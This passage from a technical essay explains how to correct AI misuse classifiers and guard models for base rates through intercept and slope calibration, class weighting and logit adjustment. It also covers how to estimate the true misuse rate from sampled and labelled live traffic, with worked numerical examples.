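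The previous section described a training set in which hard negatives made up 1% of harmless traffic but 20% of the training negatives. Suppose the pool is 20 million conversations. The developer keeps 1,600 of about 200,000 hard negatives, or one in 125, and 6,400 of the remaining 19.8 million, or one in 3,093. The term −ln π(x) is 4.83 for hard negatives and 8.04 for the others. A conversation of the hard kind with a raw score of 0.9 has a corrected score of 0.067, compared with 0.0036 under the uniform correction.

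This calculation needs no extra constant because a pool of 20 million conversations should contain 2,000 cases of misuse, the same as the developer's number of positives. In general, with n₁ positives and a pool of M conversations, the developer also adds ln[n₁/(τM)] during training. The estimated base rate τ appears only in this constant, so a new estimate still requires only a new intercept.

The alternative is to weight each negative by 1/π(x). Wang and colleagues explain that this can make training unstable, because a negative with a tiny chance of selection dominates the loss if it is selected. Their correction uses the logarithm of π(x), which changes much more slowly than 1/π(x). They prove that the correction is at least as precise as weighting in large samples, and they tested both on advertising data with more than 300 billion examples. The correction ranked clicks better than weighting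 did, and the difference was clearest when they kept very few negatives. Results were best when they also set a minimum chance of selection, so that the sample mixed easy negatives with hard ones.

Their proofs assume that the model is correct. Fithian and Hastie's local case-control sampling relaxes that assumption. It keeps each example with a probability equal to the pilot model's error on it, so a negative with a pilot score of 0.01 is kept one time in 100 and a positive with that score 99 times in 100. The researcher then fits a new model to the kept examples and adds the pilot's coefficients to the result. If the model is correct and the pilot is good, the variance is exactly twice that of a fit to the full data, however few examples remain. The method still approaches the best fit for the population when the model is wrong, as long as the pilot does. Fithian and Hastie suggest using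 a weighted fit as the pilot.

They compared the methods on simulated data in which 1% of examples were positive and the model had the wrong shape.

| Method | Squared bias | Variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted, corrected | 0.15 | 0.043 | 0.19 |
| Weighted | 0.023 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Local case-control | 0.0049 | 0.025 | 0.03 |

Weighting removed most of the bias but added about as much variance, so total error barely fell. Local case-control sampling had about a sixth of the total error of either method. The comparison favors local case-control sampling because the positives and negatives came from one population and the simulation supplied correct labels for all of them. A developer whose positives come from red teams doesn't have a dataset like this.

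Every method that depends on π(x) requires the developer to know it. A program that selects conversations by score can record each one's selection probability. If it takes the 1,600 highest-scoring conversations, π(x) is zero for everything below the cutoff, and the developer has to add a random sample of the rest. Hard negatives that people write have no selection probability, so neither the log-odds correction nor weighting by 1/π(x) can correct for their inclusion.

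## Whether the corrections hold for fine-tuned neural classifiers

Statisticians derived both corrections for models with a few coefficients, but most misuse classifiers are language models with millions or billions of them. The intercept correction still applies in principle, because these classifiers end in the same logistic step, but their log-odds are often too extreme. Long training can also remove the effect of class weights.

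### Where to find the log-odds

An encoder is a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers instead of writing a reply. To make a classifier from it, a developer adds an output head, which scores those numbers as a probe does. The total before the logistic step, called a logit, is the log-odds, so the developer in the running example subtracts 7.82 from it. *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) describes detectors of biased text that attach the head to a special marker in encoders and to the last token in models that generate text.

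A generative guard is a language model that developers train to answer with a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". Before it writes a word, the model computes a logit z for every token in its vocabulary. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, calculate the score from the two verdict tokens alone:

p = e^z(unsafe) / [e^z(unsafe) + e^z(safe)].

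The log-odds are therefore z(unsafe) − z(safe), the gap between the two logits.

In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) calculate the probability of misuse slightly differently for a guard they built for Taiwanese prompts. They take the verdict's probability among all tokens in the vocabulary, and subtract it from one if the verdict is "safe". The difference matters after a large correction. Suppose a guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.9990, "safe" 0.0004 and all other tokens together 0.0006. The odds of misuse are 999 to 1 by their method and about 2,500 to 1 by the two-token formula. After the intercept correction, the chance of misuse is 29% by their method and 50% by the two-token formula.

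A linear probe's total is also the log-odds only if the developer trained the probe on labels with the logistic loss. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, also tested probes trained without labels. Such a probe's score has no fixed relation to log-odds, so subtracting 7.82 from it would be meaningless.

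### Why overconfidence breaks a constant shift

Suppose the correct log-odds for some group of conversations in the training sample are 5, but the trained model gives 10. The error is hard to see in the raw scores, because the model gives a probability of 0.99995 instead of 0.9933. Subtracting 7.82 to correct for the base rate leaves log-odds of 2.18, or a 90% chance of misuse, but the correct result is 5 − 7.82 = −2.82, or 5.6%.

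Choosing a different constant doesn't help. Subtracting 12.82 would fix this group, but a group whose log-odds had doubled from 2 to 4 would then get −8.82 instead of −5.82, which makes its odds 20 times too low. The developer has to correct the slope as well as the intercept:

live log-odds = a + b × (raw log-odds) − 7.82.

The developer can estimate a and b by fitting a logistic regression to examples held back from training, with the raw log-odds as the only feature. In this example a is 0 and b is 0.5. The log-odds must be halved before 7.82 is subtracted, because subtracting first and then halving would give a 75% chance of misuse. The classifier's ranking of conversations stays the same as long as b is positive.

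The examples have to be held back because training distorts the scores of the examples it uses. Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, simulated 10,000 examples with 4,000 features, of which 15% were positive. A developer with 2,000 positives, 8,000 negatives and a large probe would be in a similar position. A linear classifier separated the two classes perfectly in training, although their distributions overlapped. It moved every example that would have fallen on the wrong side of the boundary, or too close to it, out to a fixed distance. More than half of the positives ended up at that distance. New examples were not moved in this way, so the classes overlapped again, and the classifier made more errors on the rarer class. Lyu and colleagues saw the same pattern in a classifier trained on an encoder's output for 6,377 film reviews,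 2% of which were in the rare class.

Real guard models are overconfident too. Liu and colleagues tested nine of them on public datasets and measured their expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when predictions are grouped by confidence. Even the best guards had average calibration errors of 14.4% on user prompts and 11.4% on model responses. On jailbreak attempts, WildGuard classified prompts well, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 92.8%, but its calibration error was 34.9%.

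Liu and colleagues then tried to correct the scores without retraining, using temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number. This changes the slope of the log-odds but leaves the intercept term a at zero. They chose the number on one small dataset and applied it to the others. The average error on responses fell for eight of the nine guards, but by no more than 3.3 percentage points.

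Contextual calibration changes the constant instead. It subtracts the log-odds that the guard gives to an input with no content, such as a single space. WildGuard gives a space a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the method adds 5.3 to its log-odds of "unsafe". This raised WildGuard's average error on prompts from 14.4% to 24.1%. For Llama Guard 2, the method adds 4.5, which lowered the error from 22.9% to 20.0%. A constant taken from a blank input is evidently a poor substitute for one based on known sampling rates.

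Calibration error is also too coarse a measure for rare misuse. Even with 100 equal bins, the top bin would hold every raw score that the intercept correction converts to a probability above 3.8%. The fitted slope has a similar weakness, because the developer has to extrapolate it to the highest scores, and only labelled live traffic can show whether it holds there.

### Why class weights can lose their effect

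Class weights matter most when a model must trade errors on one class against errors on the other, as the straight line does in the warning-sign example. They matter less for a network that can classify every training example correctly, because it does not face that trade-off.

The logistic loss shows why. If an example is on the correct side of the boundary with log-odds of size m, its loss is approximately e^(−m) once m is large. Giving it a weight w changes the loss to

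w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w)).

The weight therefore has the same effect as moving the example closer to the boundary by ln w. In the running example, one negative counts as much as 2,500 positives, so the weighting equals a shift of 7.82 units of log-odds. That shift is large when typical log-odds are around 5. But if the network has separated the classes, it can always reduce the loss further by making its log-odds larger. When they reach several hundred, a shift of 7.82 barely affects where the boundary lies.

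Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, showed this in practice. They trained networks to tell 5,000 photographs of cats from 5,000 of dogs, with importance weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), the effect had almost disappeared. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed about a given test image, compared with 78% of networks with the same importance weights but different random starting points.

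Weights had no lasting effect even when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels, because the network could memorise the wrong labels too. Removing examples from one class did have a lasting effect, as did an L2 penalty, which discourages large coefficients and so stops the log-odds from growing without limit. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, made no difference.

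Later research has narrowed the claim. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the image experiments and again found that weights have their effect early in training, and that L2 regularization preserves this effect but dropout does not. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021), Ke Alexander Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the loss function rather than the size of the network. If the loss falls as a power of m instead of exponentially, a weight multiplies m by a constant factor, which still matters when m is huge. Their loss beat weighted cross-entropy by as much as 9% in test accuracy. However, a model trained with such a loss doesn't generally output log-odds, which would make it awkward for the developer to use.

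Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied the case where a developer retrains only the last layer of a network and has more examples than features. Weights still work if the classes overlap, but the right weight depends on the number of features per example, δ. Stromberg and colleagues wanted equal error rates in the two classes. For a squared-error loss and normally distributed features, they showed that the rare class, with share π, needs a weight of

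(1 − π)/π + [(1 − π)/π − 1] × δ/(2π − δ).

With 20% positives, the usual balancing weight is 4. If there are 2,000 features for 10,000 examples, δ is 0.2 and the formula gives a weight of 7. With 4,000 features or more, no weight makes the error rates equal. The developer can't use these particular weights, because the goal is to match live traffic rather than balance the classes, but they show that a nominal weight can have much less effect than its size suggests.

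Most developers stop training before class weights lose all their effect. In Byrd and Lipton's test on the text encoder BERT, the more extreme weightings took over 100 epochs to settle, but people usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. Chu and colleagues trained for about one epoch. After so few epochs, the class weights still affect the classifier, but a developer can't tell how much from the weights alone, and the scores may be calibrated to neither the training sample nor live traffic.

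Intercept correction is therefore safer than weighting for a neural classifier, provided the developer calibrates the slope first. The developer can check that the classifier's average score before correction matches the known share of misuse cases in the held-out sample, as it should. The main argument for weighting is also weaker here, because a flexible network is less likely to have the wrong functional form.

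### Logit adjustment

Researchers who train image classifiers use a version of the intercept correction called logit adjustment, which subtracts the logarithm of each class's share of the training data from that class's logit. Menon and colleagues introduced it in 2021 for datasets in which a few classes have most of the examples. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) derives it from Bayes' theorem.

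This adjustment corrects for the training mix but assumes that every class is equally common in use. For the developer's two-class classifier, trained on a sample with 20% misuse, it would raise the log-odds of misuse by 1.39 instead of lowering them by 7.82. The intercept correction also requires adding the logarithm of each class's share in live use. *Long-tailed Visual Recognition via Gaussian Clouded Logit Adjustment* (2023) mentions a variant called LADE that adjusts to the class shares of the test data in this way.

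A second version adds the adjustment to the log-odds inside the training loss and removes it when the classifier is used, much as Wang, Zhang and Wang did for hard negatives. For examples far from the decision boundary, adding a constant to the log-odds inside the loss is the same as multiplying the loss by a weight. The effect of the adjustment can therefore fade during long training, as the effect of weights does.

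Bhat, More and colleagues (2024), in *Prior2Posterior*, question whether the class shares in the training data are the right numbers to subtract. They calculated a network's "effective prior" by averaging its predicted probabilities, and found that it was more skewed towards the common classes than the training data was. On a dataset of 100 image classes, where the most common class had 200 times as many examples as the rarest, the uncorrected network was 43.4% accurate on balanced test data. Subtracting the effective prior raised this to 49.6%, but subtracting the class shares achieved most of that gain, reaching 48.7%.

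If the developer's classifier had an average score of 0.25 instead of 0.2 on the held-back sample, this method would change the constant from 7.82 to 8.11. The term a in the calibration formula already allows for this kind of error. A correct average is not enough, because a classifier can have one and still give log-odds twice as large as they should be.

Developers can also correct the same imbalance twice. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) reports an accuracy of 45.8% with balanced resampling, 47.2% with logit adjustment and 45.0% with both. Compared with logit adjustment alone, using both raised accuracy on the rarest classes from 26.1% to 31.4% but lowered it on the most common classes from 62.4% to 48.7%. As with balancing weights, the developer has to calculate the constant from the mix that the network was actually trained on.

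### Experiments with different training mixes

In a recent direct comparison of training mixes, Chu and colleagues fine-tuned one version of Llama Guard 3 on Taiwanese prompts, of which 7.18% were unsafe, and another on a balanced set. They tested both on 665 prompts, 20% of them unsafe.

| | 7.18% unsafe | 50% unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | 16,267 | 2,336 |
| Unsafe test prompts flagged (of 133) | 125 | 128 |
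| Safe test prompts flagged (of 532) | 1 | 5 |
| Precision | 0.992 | 0.962 |
| F1 | 0.965 | 0.962 |
| AUPRC | 0.970 | 0.950 |

Chu and colleagues conclude that training on the natural mix reduces false alarms. But moving from the natural 7.18% unsafe to a balanced 50% should raise the model's log-odds by 2.56 even if it learns nothing different, so it would flag more safe and unsafe prompts at the same threshold. The balanced version did flag more of both. The AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, would be better evidence because it depends on how well the model ranks prompts and not on one threshold. It is slightly higher for the natural mix, but that version also had seven times as many training examples.

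The false alarm counts differ by four prompts. With one false alarm in 532 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate runs from about 0.005% to 1.0%. Over that range, at a base rate of one in 10,000 and a recall of 0.94, the classifier's precision could be anywhere from 1% to 66%.

The 7.18% is not a measured rate of misuse either. Of the 1,302 unsafe prompts, 633 came from a language model, 621 from a bulletin board, and only 48 from conversations with an AI assistant. Those 48 are 0.23% of 21,012 distinct prompts, although the automatic filter that chose prompts for human review may have missed some unsafe ones.

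By contrast, *Benchmarking LLMs for Threat Level Determination* (2026) reports better results with balanced training data. Models fine-tuned on the full, unbalanced dataset predicted the most common threat level in more than 90% of test cases. Training on 111 examples of each level greatly improved macro-F1, the unweighted average of the classes' F1 scores. Macro-F1 rewards a model for predicting rare classes more often, so shifting the logits might have produced some of the same gain without discarding data.

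Mishra and colleagues tried six ways of handling a training set that was 3.7% harmful on each of five classifiers: two encoders, two generative guards and a model with a small decision head. For each classifier, they kept the method with the highest recall on validation data, or the best F1 if recall was close. They kept oversampling for one encoder and one guard, plain training for the other encoder, a weighted loss for the other guard, and focal loss for the decision model. Focal loss gives less weight to examples the model already classifies well.

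The winning methods had AUPRCs of 0.65 to 0.89 on the test set. Mishra and colleagues give no test results for the losing methods, so we can't tell from their comparison how much the choice of method matters. They also set each threshold to maximise F1 on validation data, which would hide any constant error in the log-odds. The best classifier, Llama Guard 3, had a precision of 0.749 and a recall of 0.876 when 3.56% of examples were harmful. These figures imply a false positive rate of about 1.1%, so if one example in 10,000 were harmful, its precision would be 0.8%.

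Canavan and colleagues came closest to testing a realistic imbalance. They trained methods on unlabelled computer commands, of which 50%, 99% or 100% were safe, and measured how well each method ranked malicious commands above safe ones. When 99% or 100% of the commands were safe, no method trained on them had an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained instead on labelled examples of an easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, reached 0.87 with a large language model but only 0.67 with a smaller one.

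Shifting the intercept cannot fix a poor ranking, so this failure is more serious than miscalibration. It may not carry over to the developer's classifier, because a method without labels has to find the difference between safe and malicious commands by itself, and it has no malicious examples to learn from when the data is 100% safe.

These experiments measured precision, recall, F1 and ranking, but not whether corrected scores matched the frequency of misuse at a realistic base rate. Shi, Zheng and Yu (2024), in *Deep non-parametric logistic model with case-control data and external summary information*, tested corrected log-odds on simulated data with known true values. They trained neural networks on 500 positives and 500 negatives, with a weighted loss and an estimated base rate. Averaged over 100 runs, the networks' log-odds closely followed the true curves. Without the weights, the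 curves had the right shape but were off by a constant, as the theory predicts.

Positives made up 19% to 35% of the population in those simulations, so the constant was between 0.6 and 1.5, compared with 7.82 in the running example. The simulations also used only one feature, which makes it hard for a network to separate overlapping classes. Shi and colleagues prove that their method approaches the true log-odds as the sample grows, but the proof assumes a fixed limit on the size of the network's outputs, which ordinary fine-tuning does not impose.

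## Where an estimate of the misuse rate comes from and how it errs

Both repairs need the misuse rate τ, and a case-control sample contains no information about it. The developer has to estimate it from live traffic, either by labelling some conversations or by studying the classifier's scores on unlabelled ones. Either way, the developer must first decide what the rate should count.

### The unit, the policy and the period

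A base rate is the fraction of messages, conversations, users or another unit that breaks a particular policy in a particular period. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives rates in two units for three kinds of distress. These rates show how much a base rate depends on the unit, although they don't measure misuse.

| Signs of | Weekly users | Messages | Ratio | Difference in log-odds |
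|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 7 | 1.95 |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% | 3 | 1.10 |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 0.15% | 0.03% | 5 | 1.61 |

If a developer used the weekly user rate for psychosis or mania to correct a classifier that scores messages, the intercept would be ln 7 = 1.95 too high, and all the corrected odds would be seven times too high. The factor of seven is rough because OpenAI rounded the message rate to one digit. The true ratio of the user rate to the message rate could be from about 4 to 15.

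The user rate is higher than the message rate because one such message is enough to count a user. If the affected users send as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages shows these signs. Unlike the message rate, the user rate tends to rise with the length of the period, since more people will send at least one such message in a month than in a week.

The policy can change along with the unit. In the row on suicide, OpenAI counted users who gave explicit indications of planning or intent, but its message count also included implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The ratio of 3 therefore reflects both the change of unit and the broader definition used for messages. OpenAI warns that all these estimates may change materially as its definitions and methods develop.

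The developer in the running example scores conversations, so it needs a rate per conversation. Converting a rate per message into a rate per conversation requires knowing how the misuse messages cluster. If misuse makes up 0.01% of messages and each case fills a long conversation, the rate per conversation could be below 0.01%. If each case is a single message in a conversation of ten, the rate is 0.1%.

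### Published figures on misuse

Companies often publish counts of misuse without giving the total they are drawn from. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI gave no baseline for that number. OpenAI also refers only cases that it notices and judges serious enough to report, so the count depends on the company's detection and policy as well as its users' behaviour. More data may follow. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027.

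Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and says they aren't typical misuse. A developer could use them to learn what attacks look like, but not to estimate how common attacks are.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) measured a related problem in real conversations, where an AI model might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe risk, a distorted view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of interactions. The researchers consider their estimates of actual harm a likely lower bound, because someone who regrets following an AI's advice may never return to the conversation to say so. Estimates of the misuse rate are also likely to be too low when a user's purpose becomes clear only from what they do outside the conversation.

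An estimated rate can also be too low because the data leave out people who misuse the model. According to The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT*, OpenAI's usage study excluded banned accounts, deleted accounts and users who had opted out of training. That is reasonable in a study of ordinary use. But suppose 60 of the developer's 100 misuse conversations per million came from accounts that the company later banned. A sample without those accounts would give a rate of about 0.4 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000.

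### Counting misuse in a random sample

The most direct method is to label a random sample of live conversations and count the cases of misuse. The standard deviation of the count is about its square root, so with k cases the relative standard error of the estimated rate is about 1/√k, or 18% for 30 cases. At a base rate of one in 10,000, finding 30 cases takes about 300,000 labels, or 5,000 hours of work at one minute each.

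The 95% confidence interval for a count of 30 runs from about 20 to 43, so the developer would know only that τ is between 0.7 and 1.4 in 10,000. That range makes the constant in the intercept correction uncertain by about 0.4 in either direction. Halving the standard error requires four times as many labels.

A small sample may contain no misuse, but it still gives an upper bound on the rate. If the rate is τ, the chance of finding no positives in n random conversations is (1 − τ)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when τ is about 3/n. So a random sample of 10,000 conversations with no positives rules out rates above about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. The sample gives no lower bound, and a developer who set τ to zero on this evidence would give every conversation a corrected score of zero.

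### Sampling where misuse is likely

Reviewers can find more positives with the same number of labels if they look where misuse is likely. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the image-sharing site Pinterest has run daily for over a year to estimate the share of views that go to content violating a given policy. An image with 1,000 views therefore counts 1,000 times as much as an image with one.

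The system takes a risk score for each item from Pinterest's existing safety models and gives the item a sampling weight of roughly its number of views multiplied by that score. Items without a score get a typical one, and a small constant keeps every weight above zero so that any item can be sampled. The system then draws a random number U between 0 and 1 for each item, computes −ln(U) divided by the item's weight, and keeps the items with the smallest results. Items with larger weights are therefore more likely to be sampled.

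Next, a language model labels the sampled items using a prompt that contains the policy and instructions that human experts have reviewed. Before Pinterest introduces a new measurement, it compares the model's results with majority votes of three human reviewers. It then keeps checking a random part of each day's sample.

The final step divides each item's contribution by its probability of selection to correct for the oversampling of risky items. Suppose two images have 1,000 views each, with risk scores of 0.5 and 0.01. The first is 50 times as likely to enter the sample, so if both are selected, the first counts one-fiftieth as much as the second. The estimated rate is the reweighted number of violating views divided by the reweighted number of all views. The engineers calculate a 95% confidence interval from the spread of the reweighted contributions and check it by repeatedly resampling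 the day's draws.

The risk score affects only which items are sampled, so a bad score makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. Dobi and colleagues tested this by making the scores worse in a simulation. The confidence interval became up to 63% wider, but the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate. In production, using the scores raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11.

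Relying too heavily on the scores to choose the sample makes the estimate less precise. In another simulation, Dobi and colleagues raised each score to the fourth power before sampling. Violations then made up 20% of the sample, compared with 1.9% with the plain scores, but the confidence interval was 2.9 times wider. A few items with a tiny chance of selection had such large weights that they dominated the estimate.

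The developer can use the misuse classifier in the same way. Of a million live conversations, it flags about 10,089, including 90 of the 100 cases of misuse. If reviewers label a random 5,000 of the flagged conversations and a random 5,000 of the unflagged ones, they should find about 45 cases of misuse among the flagged ones. Each flagged conversation in the sample represents about two in traffic, so these 45 represent the 90 cases the classifier flagged.

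The ten cases that the classifier missed are much harder to count. A sample of 5,000 unflagged conversations has only about a 5% chance of containing one of them. If it does, that conversation represents 198 others and raises the estimate from about 90 per million to about 290. The estimate is right on average, but its relative standard error is about 45%. Labelling 10,000 conversations at random would be worse, with a relative standard error of 100%. Reviewers would need nearly 50,000 random labels to match the guided sample.

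The best split puts about three-quarters of the labels on unflagged conversations, which lowers the standard error to about 40%.

Pinterest keeps its rates confidential, but its published precision suggests that they are much higher than one in 10,000. For one policy, it labels 10,000 items a day and can detect a 5% relative change from one week to the next. That takes roughly 900 positives a day, according to the formula Dobi and colleagues give. Since the risk scores raised the share of positives almost elevenfold for this policy, its base rate is probably around 0.8%. The same number of labels would give a much less precise estimate for misuse that is 80 times rarer.

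### How labelling errors inflate the rate

These calculations assume correct labels. Let r be the labeller's recall and f its false positive rate. The labeller marks a fraction r of the misuse and a fraction f of everything else, so

measured rate = rτ + f(1 − τ).

A labeller with a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1% sounds accurate. The table shows what it would report.

| True rate | Measured rate | Measured / true |
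|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.00% | 1.0 |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 1.9 |
| 0.01% | 0.109% | 10.9 |
| 0.001% | 0.101% | 101 |

At a true rate of 1%, the missed cases and the false alarms happen to cancel. At lower rates the false alarms outnumber the missed cases, and the measured rate cannot fall below about 0.1% however rare misuse becomes. In the running example, this labeller would make both the developer's estimate of τ and the corrected odds about eleven times too high.

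Low recall distorts the estimate much less. A labeller that misses half of all misuse but has no false positives underestimates the rate by a factor of two, whether misuse is common or rare. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts to minimise false positives while keeping recall acceptable.

If the true rate is one in 10,000, the labeller can wrongly mark only one harmless conversation in 100,000 if false alarms are to stay below a tenth of that rate. To confirm such a low error rate by the 3/n rule, a human would have to check 300,000 harmless conversations and find no false positives, which is as much work as counting the misuse directly.

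People can save time by reviewing only the conversations that a language model marks as misuse. Suppose the model labels 300,000 random conversations, of which 30 are misuse. It marks 27 of these and about 300 harmless ones, so reviewers read about 327 conversations instead of 300,000. If they reject all the false positives, the developer divides the remaining 27 by the model's recall of 0.9 and estimates that 30 of the conversations are misuse.

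This depends on how well the reviewers handle the hardest cases. At Pinterest, the labeller's false positives typically lay close to the policy line. If reviewers wrongly confirmed one in 20 of the 300, they would add 15 cases to the 27 real ones and raise the estimate by more than half. Even people applying a written policy disagree, and Dobi and colleagues found that a majority vote of three human reviewers had an F1 score about three points higher than a single reviewer's.

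### Subtracting known errors

If the developer knows r and f, solving the previous equation for τ removes the bias:

τ = (measured rate − f) / (r − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. With a measured rate of 0.109%, a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, it gives the true rate of 0.01%.

The numerator is a small difference between two much larger numbers, so a small error in f can change the estimate a lot. Suppose the developer estimates f by having experts check the labeller's work on 10,000 harmless conversations. The experts should find ten false positives, but could easily find eight or twelve.

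| False positives in 10,000 | Estimated f | Estimated τ |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 3.2 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 0.10% | 1.0 in 10,000 |
| 12 | 0.12% | −1.2 in 10,000 |

A difference of two false positives is enough to triple the estimated rate or make it negative. The standard error of f is √(0.001/10,000), or about 0.03%, and dividing by r − f gives a standard error of 3.5 in 10,000 for τ. Reducing that to 20% of the true rate would take expert labels on about 3.1 million harmless conversations. Counting misuse directly to the same precision takes 25 positives, or about 250,000 labels. At this base rate, the correction therefore needs about twelve times as many expert labels as the direct count it is meant to replace.

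The validation sample also has to resemble the traffic. If experts check the labeller only on easy conversations, they will underestimate f and so overestimate the misuse rate. Pinterest draws its validation sample with the same selection probabilities as its main sample. It applies the correction only when the estimated f exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate or when human checks show a large enough bias.

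Medical researchers have run into the same difficulty at much higher base rates. *When Bayes goes bad* (Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a survey of COVID-19 antibodies in Melbourne, in which 77 of 4,799 blood samples tested positive, or 1.6%. The test had detected 97 of 102 known infections and given three false positives on 800 samples from before the pandemic. With these numbers, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives a prevalence of 1.3%. But three false positives in 800 are compatible with any false positive rate between about 0.08% and 1.1%, and the corrected prevalence falls from 1.6% to 0.5% across that range.

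A more complex model does not necessarily improve the estimate. The original researchers estimated the prevalence and the test's error rates together, while adjusting for differences between blood donors and the city's population. As they added variables such as postcode and age, the estimated prevalence kept falling. Kuh and colleagues traced this to feedback within the model: each added variable strengthened the model's built-in assumptions about prevalence, which shifted the estimated false positive rate and so lowered the estimated prevalence.

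Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to stabilise the estimated failure rate when a language model judges another model's outputs. They also estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but confine each error rate to a 75% credible interval from a small set of human labels. This adds some bias but reduces variance. It lowered the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat the judge as equally reliable on all outputs. A gain of that size would still leave the developer's estimate too imprecise to be useful, because with ten false positives in 10,000, the interval for f alone would allow any τ from zero to about 4 in 10,000.

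### Estimating the rate from unlabelled traffic

Another group of methods avoids labelling live traffic altogether. The simplest treats the misuse classifier itself as the imperfect labeller. If its recall R and false positive rate F are the same in live traffic as on held-out examples, then

τ = (flag rate − F) / (R − F).

This is the Rogan-Gladen formula with different inputs. In 2018, Lipton, Wang and Smola developed a version for any number of classes, called black-box shift estimation because it needs only a classifier's decisions, not its internal workings. It measures how often the classifier confuses each pair of classes on held-out data, then finds the mix of classes that would produce the classifier's decisions on live traffic. It requires label shift, examples of every live class in the training data, and a classifier whose decisions distinguish the classes. With two classes, the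 last condition means R must differ from F.

With a flag rate of 1.0089%, R = 0.9 and F = 0.01, the formula gives exactly one in 10,000. But the classifier's false positive rate is ten times that of the labeller in the previous example. If the developer measured F on 8,000 held-out negatives, its standard error would be 0.11%, which gives τ a standard error of 12.5 in 10,000. A higher threshold would lower F, but a single false positive in 8,000 is 1.25 in 10,000, which is more than τ.

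Saerens and colleagues, whose formula for correcting scores appeared earlier, also proposed estimating τ from the scores instead of from yes-or-no decisions. The developer starts with a guess for τ, uses it to correct the score of every live conversation, and takes the average corrected score as the next guess. Repeating this until the guess stops changing gives the value of τ that best fits the unlabelled scores. The method requires label shift and original scores that are calibrated on the training sample.

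Suppose the developer's classifier gives only two scores, 0.957 for conversations it flags and 0.025 for the rest, which match the shares of misuse in those two groups in the training sample. The estimate starts at the sample's overall misuse fraction of 0.2 and falls to 0.034, 0.011 and 0.006 in the first three rounds. It then falls more slowly, and takes about 300 rounds to come within 10% of the true rate of 0.0001.

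A small departure from label shift can make either estimate badly wrong. If the live false positive rate is 1.1% instead of the 1.0% measured on held-out negatives, the estimated τ rises from 1 to 12 in 10,000. If the live rate is 0.9%, the black-box estimate is negative and the iteration moves towards zero. Changes of this size would not be surprising, because precision varied so much when Abbasi and colleagues changed the mix of harmless sessions.

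The held-out negatives cause another problem if they are random conversations that nobody has checked. They then contain misuse at the same rate as live traffic, so the classifier flags both equally often on average. This makes the numerator, and therefore the estimated misuse rate, zero on average.

### Two assumptions about what stays the same

Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, compare two assumptions, label shift and a stable calibration curve. Under label shift, misuse can become more common, but the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. A calibration curve is stable if the share of misuse at each score stays the same even when the distribution of scores changes. In that case, a researcher can label one period of traffic to learn the curve and then apply it to the scores of later periods.

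The two assumptions can lead to very different estimates. Suppose the classifier's flag rate doubles from 1% to 2% in a week. With a stable calibration curve, 0.9% of flagged conversations are still misuse, so the estimated misuse rate rises from 1 to 1.9 in 10,000. Under label shift, harmless conversations still trigger flags only 1% of the time, so the extra flags must come from more misuse, and the estimate rises to 114 in 10,000. If the cause was a news story that led many harmless users to ask about hacking, both estimates are too high, the second by a factor of more than 100.

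Wu and Resnick simulated both kinds of change with a strong and a weak classifier. With the weak classifier, a method that assumed label shift estimated 98% when the calibration curve was stable and the true rate was 33%. The calibration method, used with the same classifier, estimated 24% when label shift held and the true rate was 60%. With the strong classifier, the corresponding estimates were much closer, at 63% and 53% when the true rate was 60%. A classifier can be usefully strong at these rates, but at a rate of one in 10,000, over 99% of what the developer's classifier flags is harmless.

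Wu and Resnick suggest choosing between the assumptions by asking whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label. Label shift is plausible if the label causes the text, as when people form an opinion and then write a review that expresses it. If the text causes the label, as when people read a review and decide whether it is helpful, a stable curve is more plausible, although that assumption also needs further conditions. AI misuse has features of both, because an attacker's purpose shapes the messages they write, but a reviewer decides from those messages whether they violate a policy. The developer therefore has little reason to trust either assumption without labels from live traffic.

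### Finding the intercept with outside data

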